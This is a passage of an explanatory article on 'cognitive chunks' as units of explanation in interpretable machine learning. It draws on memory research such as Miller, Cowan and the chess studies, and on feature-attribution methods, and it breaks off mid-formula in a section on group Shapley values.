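# Cognitive Chunks as Units of Explanation in Machine Learning

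## What a cognitive chunk is

In machine learning research, a cognitive chunk is one of the pieces that make up an explanation of a model's output. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University and Been Kim of Google used the term in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a paper on interpretability, the field that deals with how to present what a model does in terms people can understand. The word "chunk" comes from psychology, where it usually means several elements that a person handles as a single unit. A model may use hundreds of inputs, and few readers can use an explanation that lists them all, so some part of the explanation has to represent many inputs at once. The term "cognitive chunk" has been used both for such a part and for something the reader can treat as one item, which are not necessarily the same.

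A hypothetical hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient will return within thirty days of discharge. A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. Its inputs are several hundred billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for diagnoses and procedures, and its output is a probability. Each code is a raw feature, meaning an input in the form the model receives. For one patient the model's output is 31 percent, compared with an average of 12 percent, and a nurse wants to know why.

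She could get either of two explanations. One lists forty codes, each with an attribution, which is the amount that a feature or group of features contributed to the output. The forty attributions add up to the 19 percentage points that separate the patient from the average. The other explanation has five lines that also add up to 19: heart failure 8 points, kidney disease 5, diabetes 3, depression 2, and chronic lung disease 1. The two differ in their unit of explanation, which is the item that an explanation presents as a whole, whatever it is made up of.

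The five lines are quicker to read, but they leave out information. Suppose nine of the forty codes belong to heart failure, and seven of them add 11 points while the other two subtract 3. The line "heart failure 8" is correct, but it doesn't show the nurse that two codes lower the score. Such details can be important. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019) describes a real classifier for pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with lower mortality, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Researchers found the error by inspecting the model carefully. If they had looked only at a total for "lung disease", the other lung conditions could have hidden the negative entry for asthma.

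Fidelity, which is separate from detail, is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The sum of 8 points is faithful for this patient even though it hides the parts. Turning it into a general rule, "heart failure adds 8 points", reduces fidelity because the rule gives the wrong figure for a patient whose only heart-failure code is one of the two negative ones. In their tutorial slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Kim and Doshi-Velez list a gap of this kind among the limitations of mimic models, which are simple models trained to imitate a complicated one.

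### Testing whether a reader has understood

Researchers can test whether an explanation works by giving people a task that the explanation should make possible. Three such tasks are common in experiments on chunks.

In a simulation task, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The nurse would get the explanation and a new patient's codes, and predict whether the model flags the patient as high-risk. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the correct answer is what the model outputs, regardless of what is true. So if the model is wrong about asthma, the nurse's answer counts as correct only if it matches the model's error.

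In verification, the person is also shown a proposed output and judges whether it follows from the input and the explanation. Lage and colleagues have in mind a user who wants to check a prediction against their own expectation. An earlier study by much the same team, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used only this task. It gives the example of a salesperson checking that a recommended product fits what a customer likes.

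In the counterfactual task, a person judges whether changing one feature of the input would alter the answer. Lage and colleagues compare this to checking a model's fairness in practice by asking whether it would have made the same prediction for someone of a different race or gender. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described a version that looks harder, because the person has to find a change that would produce a desired output rather than judge one that is supplied.

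A person can do all three tasks using only the explanation and the input. Narayanan and colleagues call such tasks intrinsic. What they call extrinsic tasks, such as spotting when a system is about to make a mistake, also require facts about the world. Intrinsic tasks are much easier to run as controlled experiments, but a nurse could get a perfect score on them without knowing whether the model is right about her patient.

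### Two uses in one paper

Doshi-Velez and Kim give two lists of factors that might affect what makes a good explanation, one about the task and the user and the other about the method of explanation. The term "cognitive chunks" appears in both lists, with a different meaning in each.

In the list about users, the term appears under expertise. A person's experience affects their chunks, meaning how they organise individual pieces of information into collections. For example, a clinician may think of autism and ADHD as both developmental diseases. The clinician has this collection before any model makes a prediction, and someone with other training may not have it.

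In the list about methods, the authors define cognitive chunks as "the basic units of explanation". Chunks in this sense are part of the written explanation, and their number doesn't depend on the reader. The hospital's short explanation has five, whether a cardiologist or an accountant reads it.

In a tutorial at a machine learning conference, Kim and Doshi-Velez showed a slide comparing the strings LMCI, AIU, PSNI with ICML, UAI, NIPS, which contain the same letters. The second set consists of the names of machine learning conferences, so that audience could take it in as three chunks, while an outsider would see eleven letters. On another slide, they note more generally that an expert's background affects which chunks are available to them.

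The two uses are easy to confuse. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defends sparsity, or keeping a model to few terms, partly on the ground that people can handle at most 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once. That limit comes from memory research and applies to items as the person holds them in memory, so it supports a seven-term model only if each term is one item for the reader. That seems a safe assumption for "age", but for a term such as "ratio of two enzyme levels, adjusted for weight" it depends heavily on the reader.

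*A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (2026) separates two kinds of mental structure. A concept denotes a set of things and characterises them by their regularities, while a chunk denotes a collection of things in a particular configuration. By these definitions, the clinician's "developmental disease" is a concept whose members include autism and ADHD, whereas "ICML" is a chunk of four letters in a fixed order. This matters for explanations because a reader who knows the name "ICML" can recover all four letters, but a reader given "developmental disease" can't work out which diagnosis a patient has. Readers likewise can't recover the codes grouped under the hospital's "heart failure" from the name.

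### The five factors

Doshi-Velez and Kim define chunks as units of explanation and propose five factors on which the units of one explanation might differ from those of another.

*Form* is what the units are. They may be raw features, such as single billing codes. They may be derived features that mean something to an expert, and here the paper's examples are "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases and "chair" for a collection of pixels. Or they may be prototypes, whole examples that stand for a class of cases, as when the hospital explains its prediction by showing the record of a similar past patient. This way of sorting explanations is still current. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) has a class of explanations built on "semantic units", which break a prediction into components that carry meaning for people. (Some authors use "unit" for a part of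 the model. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) a unit is a smaller part of a neural network, such as a single neuron, that can have a meaning of its own. There the unit is the thing that needs explaining.)

*Number* is how many units the explanation contains. Its effect on the reader depends on form. A prototype can hold much more information than a feature, so three past patients may take more effort to read than forty codes. The authors ask whether people can handle similar numbers of prototypes and features, and how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, but they answer neither question.

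*Compositionality* is whether the units have a structure, such as rules or a hierarchy, that limits how much a person has to process at once. An explanation could, for example, define a new unit from raw ones and then use the new unit in their place. The hospital could state once which codes make up "unstable heart failure" and use only the name after that.

Explanations also differ in *monotonicity* and other interactions between units. In the simplest case the contributions add up, as the nurse's five lines do. In a monotone model, increasing a unit can move the output in only one direction, so worse kidney disease never lowers the predicted risk. Units can also interact in more complicated ways. Kidney disease might add 5 points alone but 12 in a patient who also has heart failure, and a list with one number per condition has no obvious place for this. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether some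 functions come more naturally to people than others.

The last factor is *uncertainty and stochasticity*, or how well people understand chance and measures of uncertainty. It fits the list a little awkwardly, because it concerns the numbers attached to the units ("8 points, give or take 4") more than the units themselves.

Doshi-Velez and Kim labeled these five dimensions a hypothesis in the heading and said that the list was not exhaustive. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would fill in a large table with real tasks as rows and methods of explanation as columns, where each cell records how well people did at that task with that method. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under thirty. Statistical methods could then extract the hidden dimensions that make some methods suit some tasks. Filling each cell takes an expensive experiment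 in a real application, so they guessed at the dimensions in advance and suggested testing the guesses with cheaper experiments on simplified tasks.

### A chunk that an experimenter can count

An experiment of that sort needs chunks that the experimenter can add, remove and count, so the studies by Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues gave the term a third meaning. They used decision sets, which are collections of independent rules. The team's technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), includes a rule from an imaginary system that recommends food to aliens. Under this rule, if the alien is calm, or is nodding while the weather is sunny, it wants spices or both vegetables and grains. The condition is in disjunctive normal form, which means it is an "or" of "ands".

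Lage and colleagues define a cognitive chunk as a clause of inputs in this form that may recur throughout the decision set. A chunk is explicit, or a "defined chunk", if the explanation names the clause and uses the name afterwards. It is implicit if the clause is unnamed and appears in full wherever the rules use it. Narayanan and colleagues, for example, define the explicit chunk "windy" as "checking the news or coughing".

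The experimenters used aliens to keep out the knowledge participants would bring to a real recipe or prescription. They also supplied a dictionary listing, for instance, which foods are grains. Narayanan and colleagues write that the dictionary gives all participants "the same cognitive chunks", meaning chunks in a person's head, though their paper also calls "windy" a chunk. The 2019 report uses "the same concepts" at the corresponding point. Both versions also use "cognitive chunks" for the pieces CIA, FBI and NSA in the string CIAFBINSA. Those pieces help because the reader already knows the agencies. Participants didn't already know that coughing is windy, and they in fact took longer when the explanation named its chunks than when it left them implicit.

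| Sense of "cognitive chunk" | Where it exists | Who makes it | How it is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's way of organising elements into collections | In the user's knowledge | The user, through experience | By inference from what the user recalls or does |
| Basic unit of an explanation | On the page | Whoever designs the explanation | By counting the items shown |
| Clause of inputs that may recur in a set of rules | In the rules, with or without a name | Whoever writes the rules, or the algorithm that learns them | By counting distinct clauses |

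The top right-hand cell is the least certain, because psychologists have no settled way to count the chunks in a person's head. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, calls measurement a continuing issue. The word "chunk" has no settled meaning in psychology either, and Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) devote an article, *What's in a Name?*, to its multiple meanings.

In the hospital example, suppose that eleven billing codes tend to occur together, including those for wound care, home oxygen and missed dialysis. The designers of the explanation put them on one line, "transition burden 6 points", using a phrase the nurse has never seen.

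Transition burden counts as one unit of explanation, just as heart failure does. It also counts as one clause if it is defined as "any of these eleven codes", and it would still count if the designers deleted the name. If it is instead a weighted sum of the eleven codes, it isn't a clause of this kind. When the nurse first reads the term, she has no such chunk in her own knowledge. She has to think about up to eleven codes and attach a new phrase to them, which may be more work than thinking about the codes alone.

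That verdict may be too harsh. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* describes chunking as labeling a set of information so that the set can serve as one unit. It compares this to people in a meeting who talk about "Plan A" and "Plan B" and go to the documents when they need the details. The label doesn't have to mean anything. If the nurse has the list of codes at hand, she can check once whether a patient has any of them and then treat transition burden as a yes or no. This could well be enough for a simulation task, but to decide whether 6 points is a sensible amount, she has to look at the codes themselves.

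Unlike a blank label such as "Plan A", "transition burden" sounds like a clinical idea, so she may interpret it as whatever she associates with a difficult discharge, which may have little to do with wound care or oxygen. "Windy" has the same defect, but is too absurd to mislead anyone. Even "heart failure" has it to some degree, since what a cardiologist means by the term may not match the nine billing codes the hospital has filed under it.

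## Chunks in human memory

A memory chunk is a group of elements that a person has already learned and can recall as one item. Whether "heart failure" is a chunk for the nurse depends on what she learned before she saw the explanation. Psychologists have studied chunks since the 1950s, mostly with materials much simpler than hospital records, such as strings of digits, lists of words and chess positions.

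A reader who knows the three agencies in CIAFBINSA, for example, has three items to remember instead of nine.

### Items and bits

The word "chunk" entered the study of memory in 1956, when the psychologist George Miller published *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. He had started from the idea that memory holds a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A binary digit carries 1 bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word picked at random from a list of a thousand about 10. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If 23 bits were the limit, they could repeat only two or three words from that list.

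A researcher named Hayes had subjects listen to lists at one item per second and repeat them back. Their span, meaning how long a list they could repeat, was about nine for binary digits and about five for one-syllable words. The five words contained about 50 bits and the nine digits only 9, so span varied far more in bits than in items. Miller concluded that immediate memory can hold a limited number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one contains, and he called the items chunks to distinguish them from bits.

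Miller admitted that he couldn't say exactly what a chunk was. Hayes had found a memory span of five words, but those words contained about fifteen speech sounds, so one could equally report the span as fifteen sounds. The recall results alone don't show which unit people used, though it seems obvious that they were recalling words, because they had learned those words long ago.

Miller also took the number seven less seriously than many who have quoted him since. It had appeared in several unrelated experiments, and he suspected that this was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

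### Making chunks bigger

If the limit is on the number of chunks, people can hold more information by putting more into each one. Miller called this recoding. The simplest method he knew was to group the items, name the group, and remember the name. The hospital's designers do the same when they write "transition burden" in place of eleven billing codes.

Miller describes Sidney Smith's experiment on recoding binary digits. Miller's table shows one string of eighteen digits grouped in twos and in threes.

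| Group size | The string | New names | Items to remember | Bits per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101000100111001110 | none | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 10 00 10 01 11 00 11 10 | 2 2 0 2 1 3 0 3 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 101 000 100 111 001 110 | 5 0 4 7 1 6 | 6 | 3 |

Each of the eight possible groups of three, from 000 to 111, has a name from 0 to 7. The string contains 18 bits however one groups it, but using these names reduces the number of items from eighteen, more than any of Smith's subjects could repeat, to a manageable six.

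Smith measured twenty people and found spans of nine binary digits and seven octal digits (the digits 0 to 7). Someone who perfectly recoded each group of three binary digits as one octal digit should therefore have been able to repeat 7 × 3 = 21 binary digits. He then gave each of his recoding schemes to five people, who studied it for five or ten minutes, until they said they understood it. Every scheme raised their span, but by less than this kind of calculation predicted, and the shortfall grew with the size of the groups. Miller explained the shortfall by arguing that the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise the person loses part of the next group while still working out the name of the last one.

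Smith's own span was 12 octal digits. After long practice, he could repeat 24 binary digits by grouping them in twos, 36 in threes, and about 40 in fours or fives. The gain levelled off partly because larger groups have longer names to remember. The names for groups of five run from 0 to 31, so most have two digits, and a decimal digit can carry only 3.3 bits.

For anyone who writes explanations, the five people with ten minutes of study are more instructive than Smith. They understood their scheme but had not practiced enough to use it without effort. A nurse who has just read the definition of "transition burden" is in much the same position.

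Miller thought that in daily life people mostly recode information into words. They describe an event to themselves, remember the description, and later fill in details that seem to fit it. He cited an experiment on how names influence people's memory of drawings, and he thought the same process caused eyewitness errors. By that reasoning, a nurse who remembers a patient as "high transition burden" could later recall missed dialysis sessions when the record contained only wound care.

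### Seven or four

In most tests of memory span, people can group the items as they hear them, so they may recall more items than they hold chunks. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that made grouping difficult and put the limit at about four chunks, with averages between three and five.

He relied on four kinds of evidence. Some experiments briefly show people a large display, or direct their attention elsewhere, so that they have no time to group the items. Others block people's usual memory strategies, for instance by making them repeat a single word aloud during the list. In a third kind, researchers look for a sudden drop in speed or accuracy when the number of items exceeds four. The fourth kind is indirect, such as the tendency of people who recall long lists to produce them in clusters of about four.

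Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. His example is FBICBSIBMIRS, twelve letters that an American can recall as four acronyms. He notes that even these four are not fully independent, because a person could link FBI and IRS as government agencies, and CBS and IBM as large companies. Similarly, a cardiologist expects heart failure and kidney disease to go together, so those two of the hospital's five lines may not be fully separate items for her.

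Cowan also excludes experiments with nonsense words, since an unfamiliar word may enter memory as several loosely linked syllables. If so, that would count against explanations that coin new terms, although "transition burden" at least consists of ordinary words.

Researchers dispute the figure of four. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that short-term memory is limited by time instead of number, that different materials have different limits, and that no general figure exists because the limit depends on the task. Some later experiments with chess players gave estimates closer to two. A rule that explanations should have at most seven terms therefore relies on a number that memory researchers have mostly revised downwards or abandoned.

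### Chess positions

The best-known evidence on experts' chunks comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds, which weaker players couldn't do. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did no better than anyone else, so they didn't simply have good memories. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) set out to find the chunks the masters were using.

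Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a strong amateur (a "Class A" player) and a beginner. They took twenty positions from published games, ten from the middle game with 24 to 26 pieces and ten from the endgame with 12 to 15, and made eight more by shuffling the pieces. In the memory task, the player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. In the copying task, he could look at the original as often as he liked while rebuilding it.

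To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gap between placing one piece and the next. In the copying task, gaps between pieces placed after a single look seldom exceeded two seconds, whereas gaps that included another look averaged about three. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as a boundary between chunks.

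The cut-off between short and long pauses could have been arbitrary, so they tested it by recording whether successive pieces attacked or defended each other, stood side by side, or shared a colour or type. Pieces separated by a short pause had far more of these relations than randomly chosen pieces, while those separated by a long pause had only slightly more.

| Real middle-game positions | Master | Class A | Beginner |
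|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct after one five-second look | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces in the first chunk recalled | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Average pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Average chunks recalled per position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On the shuffled boards, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and playing strength made no difference. The master's chunks were also ordinary chess patterns. Of the 77 that Chase and Simon identified, over three quarters were chains of pawns, the usual formations around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

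The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the theory. If everyone has room for the same number of chunks, skill should change only their size, yet the master recalled about two more chunks than the others. Chase and Simon had expected a constant number and said that the data did not support it. They suggested that the master might organise his chunks into some larger structure. He might also have guessed where some pieces belonged, and an expert's guesses are often right. De Groot had calculated that a player could get more than 44 percent of a position correct by setting out a typical one.

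That last possibility is a concern for anyone who tests explanations on experts. A clinician could describe the "heart failure" part of an explanation quite accurately by listing what patients with heart failure usually have, without taking in anything about the particular patient.

The study had one player at each level, and the master wasn't playing much at the time. He correctly placed 16 pieces, where de Groot's masters had placed 23 or 24 out of 25. Some of the difference arose because several positions were taken from the middle of an exchange. On nine quieter positions, the master placed 81 percent of the pieces correctly, the Class A player 49 percent and the beginner 33 percent.

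Later research kept the main finding but revised several details. Studies with more players found that masters retain a small advantage even on random boards, probably because shuffling leaves a few familiar patterns by chance. Experts' chunks also turned out to be larger. *Atomic Units of X* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026), a paper from an AI company that reviews some of this literature, cites a result by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon in which masters' largest chunks averaged 16.8 pieces. It also gives an estimate that a master knows 50,000 chunks or more. Chase and Simon had thought a modest number of variants on half a dozen types might be enough.

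A bigger difficulty was that masters could remember several boards shown one after another, and doing other tasks in between impaired their recall surprisingly little. One master trained himself to reproduce up to nine boards and replaced as many as 160 pieces correctly. Because a handful of small chunks in short-term memory can't account for that, Gobet and Simon proposed template theory. A template is a large pattern in long-term memory with a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a given opening, and slots that the player fills with whatever varies. A physician's idea of heart failure may work like this, with a core of usual findings and slots for one patient's medication and kidney function, but establishing that would require studies of physicians.

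The word "chunk" means different things in these studies. Smith made chunks deliberately by inventing names for them, while the chess master recognised chunks without trying. Cowan defines a chunk by how strongly its elements are associated, whether or not it has a name.

### How a chunk saves room

Researchers agree that familiar groups are easier to recall, but they agree less about why. The reason affects what to expect when a reader sees a group for the first time.

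Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman, among others, have treated chunking as data compression. A computer can store a file of a thousand zeros in a few characters because the file is so regular. CIAFBINSA is also regular to a reader who knows the three acronyms. Nine letters picked at random from the alphabet carry about 42 bits, while three acronyms picked at random from a thousand that the reader knows carry only about 30. Smith's random binary digits had no such regularity, and recoding them did not change the number of bits, so compression in this strict sense can't explain why his recoding worked. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* uses "compression" more loosely, calling the creation of chunks a compression device because one symbol replaces a long list of elements.

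Chunks may instead help only during recall. On this view, a person stores a trace of every letter, whether or not the letters form a chunk, and some traces fade. Someone who remembers only the F and B of "FBI" can fill in the missing letter because they know the acronym, but they can't do the same for a random triplet. A chunk therefore takes up as much space in memory as any other group of the same length, but is easier to reconstruct.

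Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory*, found a way to tell repair apart from a real saving of room by looking at memory for the other items on the list. For example, the lists FBIDQB and IFBDQB both end in DQB. People should remember DQB better in the first list if FBI takes up less room than IFB, but not if FBI is only easier to repair.

In Thalmann and colleagues' first experiment, twenty students memorized sets of nouns, including two sets of two words and two sets of four. They then had to hold two short lists in mind at once and recall both. They remembered an unfamiliar list better when the other list was one of the memorized sets, and the same benefit appeared in all four experiments. The researchers concluded that people retrieve a compact representation of the chunk from long-term memory and use it in place of the separate elements, which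 frees room for later items.

That supports the idea behind chunking, but the size of a chunk can still matter. In the first experiment it made no difference whether a chunk had two words or four, but each word belonged to only one chunk, so a student could remember just the first word. When chunks shared elements, as acronyms share letters, their size did matter, which is evidence against a fixed limit on the number of chunks regardless of size. Billing codes are more like those letters than the nouns in the first experiment, since a code for poor kidney function could belong under heart failure, kidney disease or diabetes.

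A chunk also helped people remember the other material only if it came early in the list, not at the end. With shared elements, a person has to take in each one before recognising the group, and by then the elements may already have interfered with what came earlier. The nurse has the same difficulty with the hospital's list of forty codes, because she has to notice for herself that nine of them amount to heart failure, whereas the five-line version gives her the name at once.

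The evidence is weaker for pictures and charts. *Dissociable online integration processes in visual working memory* says that findings are mixed on how efficiently people chunk visual material, and proposes that combining several objects is a different process from merging the parts of a single object. In *How does chunking improve visual working memory?*, Lin, Heisterberg and colleagues (2025) note that people remember items better when the items form an illusory shape, but that the reason is still unclear.

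### A group the reader has just learned

Suppose the nurse read a minute ago that a patient has transition burden if any of eleven codes is present. The three accounts differ on how much reading this definition would help her.

If chunking is compression, its benefit depends on how often the codes occur together. When the eleven codes nearly always do, she can infer almost everything about them from a "yes", and she gains as soon as she has grasped the rule. When they vary independently, there are 2,048 possible combinations. A "no" then identifies exactly one of them, while a "yes" leaves the other 2,047 open. The name is just as short in both cases, but in the second it omits most of the information about the codes.

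If chunks help only by repairing faded memories, a definition she read a minute ago gives her little to repair them with. It might help her recall one or two of the codes, but it wouldn't help her remember the other lines.

On the retrieval account, the gain depends on how well she has learned the group. She needs a representation in long-term memory that comes to mind readily enough to replace the eleven codes, and one reading is unlikely to produce that. At first she has to hold some of the codes along with the new name. With practice she no longer has to hold the codes, which frees the room they took up.

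No experiment described here tests a definition that someone has read only once. Thalmann and colleagues trained their participants beforehand, and Chen and Cowan, in earlier studies of word pairs, trained theirs until recall was perfect. Smith's subjects, who studied for five or ten minutes, came closest. They benefited, but less than expected. *Chunking improves symbolic sequence processing and relies on working memory gating mechanisms* reports that people who chunked consistently while learning sequences improved more than people who didn't, and their mental workload fell more over time. But they had adopted the strategy themselves, and those who relied on it more also scored higher on a separate memory test, so they may have been better learners to begin with.

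Frequency of use is therefore important. A nurse who sees "transition burden" for thirty patients a week may well come to treat it as one item, while a patient who reads a single explanation of his own risk almost certainly won't.

### Chunks and concepts

Most of the experiments above use groups whose parts have a fixed arrangement, such as letters in order or pieces on particular squares. A derived concept such as "neurological disorder", however, is usually a concept in the earlier sense, a set of things with something in common.

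The 2026 theory of concepts and chunks distinguishes the two by giving memory two kinds of hierarchy. One runs from parts to wholes, so that "black" and "cat" combine into "black cat". The other runs from particular cases to general kinds and puts "cat" near "dog" because the two words appear in similar contexts. According to the theory, a mind needs composition to describe things at more than one level and generalisation to apply what it knows to new cases.

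In their theory, a concept consists of the probability of each possible value of each attribute, and a person fills in unknown attributes with the most probable values. A reader who can't recover the codes from the words "heart failure" can therefore guess them. This works well for a typical patient. For the patient with two codes that lower the score, she will be confident but wrong about those two codes, which is where she could have learned something new from the explanation.

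A particular arrangement of pieces around a castled king is a chunk, while "castled-king position" is a concept that covers dozens of such arrangements. A chess master needs both. The line between chunks and concepts isn't always sharp, since a template has a fixed core, like a chunk, and variable slots that let it cover many arrangements, like a concept.

The phrase "neurological disorder" is probably one item for any English-speaking clinician, who can remember it as easily as "cat". Counting items therefore can't distinguish it from a true chunk such as "FBI".

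### When the explanation stays on the page

A serious objection to applying any of these limits to explanations is that Miller, Cowan and Thalmann all deal with material that people must hold in mind after it has gone. Postle and Oberauer (2020), in *Working Memory*, define working memory as the ability to keep information accessible "in the absence of relevant sensory input". The nurse's explanation is still on her screen, so she can look at it again instead of having to remember it.

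Cowan excludes experiments in which a display stays in view during recall, because people can report a few items and then look back for more. The memory limits of four and seven chunks therefore do not apply to the number of lines in an explanation. Passengers easily use railway timetables with hundreds of entries because they need only one or two at a time.

Chase and Simon's copying task is a better comparison for reading. With the board in view, the master and the beginner both placed an average of 2.0 pieces per look, and the Class A player placed 2.8. The players said they found it more comfortable to look often than to remember much. But the master worked faster, averaging 2.8 seconds between pieces when the gap included another look, compared with 3.5 for the beginner. So when the material stays available, a lack of chunks slows the reader but needn't cause errors.

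Copying a board is easier than using an explanation because a person can place each piece and then forget it. Several parts of reading put a load on memory even when the whole explanation is in view.

Definitions can add to the load on working memory. If the eleven codes that define "transition burden" are on another screen, a nurse has to remember them while reading the patient's record, or switch between the screens several times. Printing the definition beside the term removes most of this load.

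Intermediate results are harder to keep out of memory, because the page contains the rules but not the reader's answers so far. In a simulation task, the nurse might work out that a patient meets the condition for "unstable heart failure", remember that while she checks the kidney codes, and then combine the two results. Cowan sets aside tasks that mix storage and processing in this way because the two compete for the same capacity. In one such task, a person compares each new item with the one three places earlier, and even that is difficult.

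The nurse also compares the explanation with things it doesn't show, such as how the patient looked this morning or the score she had expected. If she wants to know why the risk has risen since yesterday and the system shows only today's explanation, she has to remember yesterday's.

Then she closes the screen and goes to talk to the doctor, relying entirely on memory. She will probably still remember "heart failure, kidneys, diabetes", but if the doctor asks what produced the heart failure score, she may answer from her general knowledge of heart failure.

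## Raw features, groups of features and prototypes as units

What the nurse can learn from "heart failure 8 points" also depends on what that line stands for and how the computer calculated the 8. For the same model and patient, the number can change when somebody moves a code to another line. Under some methods, it can change even when somebody only regroups the codes on the other lines.

Four questions help compare the forms a unit can take. Does the reader already know the unit? Is it a definite function of the raw inputs, so that two people with the same record would get the same value? Does the model's behaviour depend on it as a whole? How much does it contain?

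| Form of unit | Known to the reader? | Definite function of the inputs? | Does the model depend on it as a whole? | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feature, such as one billing code | Often only with a code book | Yes, it is an input | Yes, if the model uses it at all | One value |
| Transformed feature, such as the logarithm of a laboratory value | Less often than the original | Yes | Yes, if the model receives it in that form | One value |
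| Group of features, such as nine heart-failure codes | If the name is familiar | The membership is definite, but the group may have no value of its own | Only if the model uses the members together | Two to hundreds of values |
| Image region | If it follows the outline of something recognisable | Yes, once someone has chosen an algorithm to cut up the image | Not necessarily | Up to thousands of pixels |
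| Prototype, such as a past patient | Yes, as a kind of thing | The example is fixed, but similarity to it depends on the measure | Only if the model compares inputs with stored examples | A whole record |

The row for groups is the easiest to misread. "Heart failure" on the nurse's list is a set of nine codes, and 8 is their joint attribution. The set has no input value of its own, so she can't enter "heart failure: yes" into a simulation task unless someone supplies a rule such as "any of the nine codes". That rule would make heart failure a derived concept, but the model would still use the nine codes.

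A prototype, such as a past patient, is easy for a nurse to understand because she has seen many patients, but she can't tell from it which aspects of that patient matter. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar stored cases, so the past patient is part of the calculation. For most other models, someone has picked the example afterwards as an illustration.

### What "interpretable" means to different users

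In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave even a brief definition. They based their own list of feature properties on five projects in which they had explained models to people such as social workers, surgeons and security analysts. The features themselves caused much of the trouble in those projects.

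"The Need for Interpretable Features" distinguishes five kinds of user. Developers build models and theorists study how models work, so they mostly want features as the model receives them. Decision makers, who use predictions in their jobs, and impacted users, whom the predictions are about, need features described in real-world terms. Ethicists, who examine fairness and accountability, may need either version.

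Developers and theorists care whether a feature is *predictive* (correlated with the outcome) and *model-ready* (in the final format the model expects). Preparing a feature for the model often makes it worse for everyone else. Many models can't accept a category such as gender directly, so developers replace it with several yes-or-no features, a step called one-hot encoding. Child-welfare screeners who saw "gender is male: TRUE" found it confusing, so the researchers changed it back to "gender: MALE".

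Three properties matter more to decision makers and impacted users. A *readable* feature uses words or codes they know, a *human-worded* one is phrased as they would phrase it, and an *understandable* one refers to something they can reason about. For example, "log(humidity)" is readable but may not be understandable.

The remaining properties can help any user. A feature is *meaningful* if the user has reason to believe that it bears on the outcome. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for both parents lowered a child's risk score and couldn't imagine why that would be protective. The feature was clear and may well have been predictive, but it wasn't meaningful to the screener. *Abstract concepts* are combinations of features that experts define, such as "participation" in an online course, calculated from hours of video watched and homework attempted. They are close to what this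 account calls derived concepts.

A feature is *trackable* if the user can connect it to the raw data behind it, and *simulatable* if the user could recalculate it. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could mean the slope of the grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average. Simulating a feature is easier than simulating a model, but the user cannot do even that with the hospital's explanation unless it lists the nine codes.

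No one form of unit suited all five projects. The child-welfare model had more than 400 features, and Zytek and colleagues suggest combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one count to reduce the overload. Security analysts, however, found the raw internet logs more useful than the features derived from them, because they had to investigate the specific domains a suspect computer had contacted. Similarly, clinicians could get more from a patient's pulse signal than from its mean because they have practice in reading the signal, even though it contains far more data.

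### Regions of an image

A single pixel means almost nothing to a person, so explanations of image classifiers nearly always need larger units. LIME, a widely used method for explaining individual predictions, first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then masks different combinations of patches, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple model whose weights serve as the patches' attributions.

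In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) object that LIME can't revise its patches. If one patch contains half a dog and some grass, both share a single attribution. Their method builds a hierarchy of regions. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the pair of adjacent regions that scores lowest on a formula combining colour range, area and perimeter, until one region covers the whole image. It then works back down the hierarchy, splitting whichever region has the largest attribution. The method therefore uses the model's behaviour to choose among splits that colour and shape have already fixed.

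In seven experiments, the new method's regions generally matched the outlines of objects better than those of competing methods. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a method that follows colour edges will tend to produce object-shaped regions whether or not the classifier relies on the object. The paper describes the other methods' maps for one classifier as confused because they gave a lot of weight to the background, but a classifier can rely on the background. The new method also did well on a better check, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and measures how quickly the model's output recovers.

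People's own choice of regions isn't a reliable standard either. Zytek and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which participants picked the superpixels they considered most important for identifying an object. Participants also tried to classify images from superpixels chosen by either people or models. The people's selections weren't necessarily more helpful than the models'.

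### A group's share of the output

The usual way to calculate attributions comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output, measured from its average. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, define it as the model's expected output for cases that share this patient's values on the features in S. With M features, the Shapley value of feature j is

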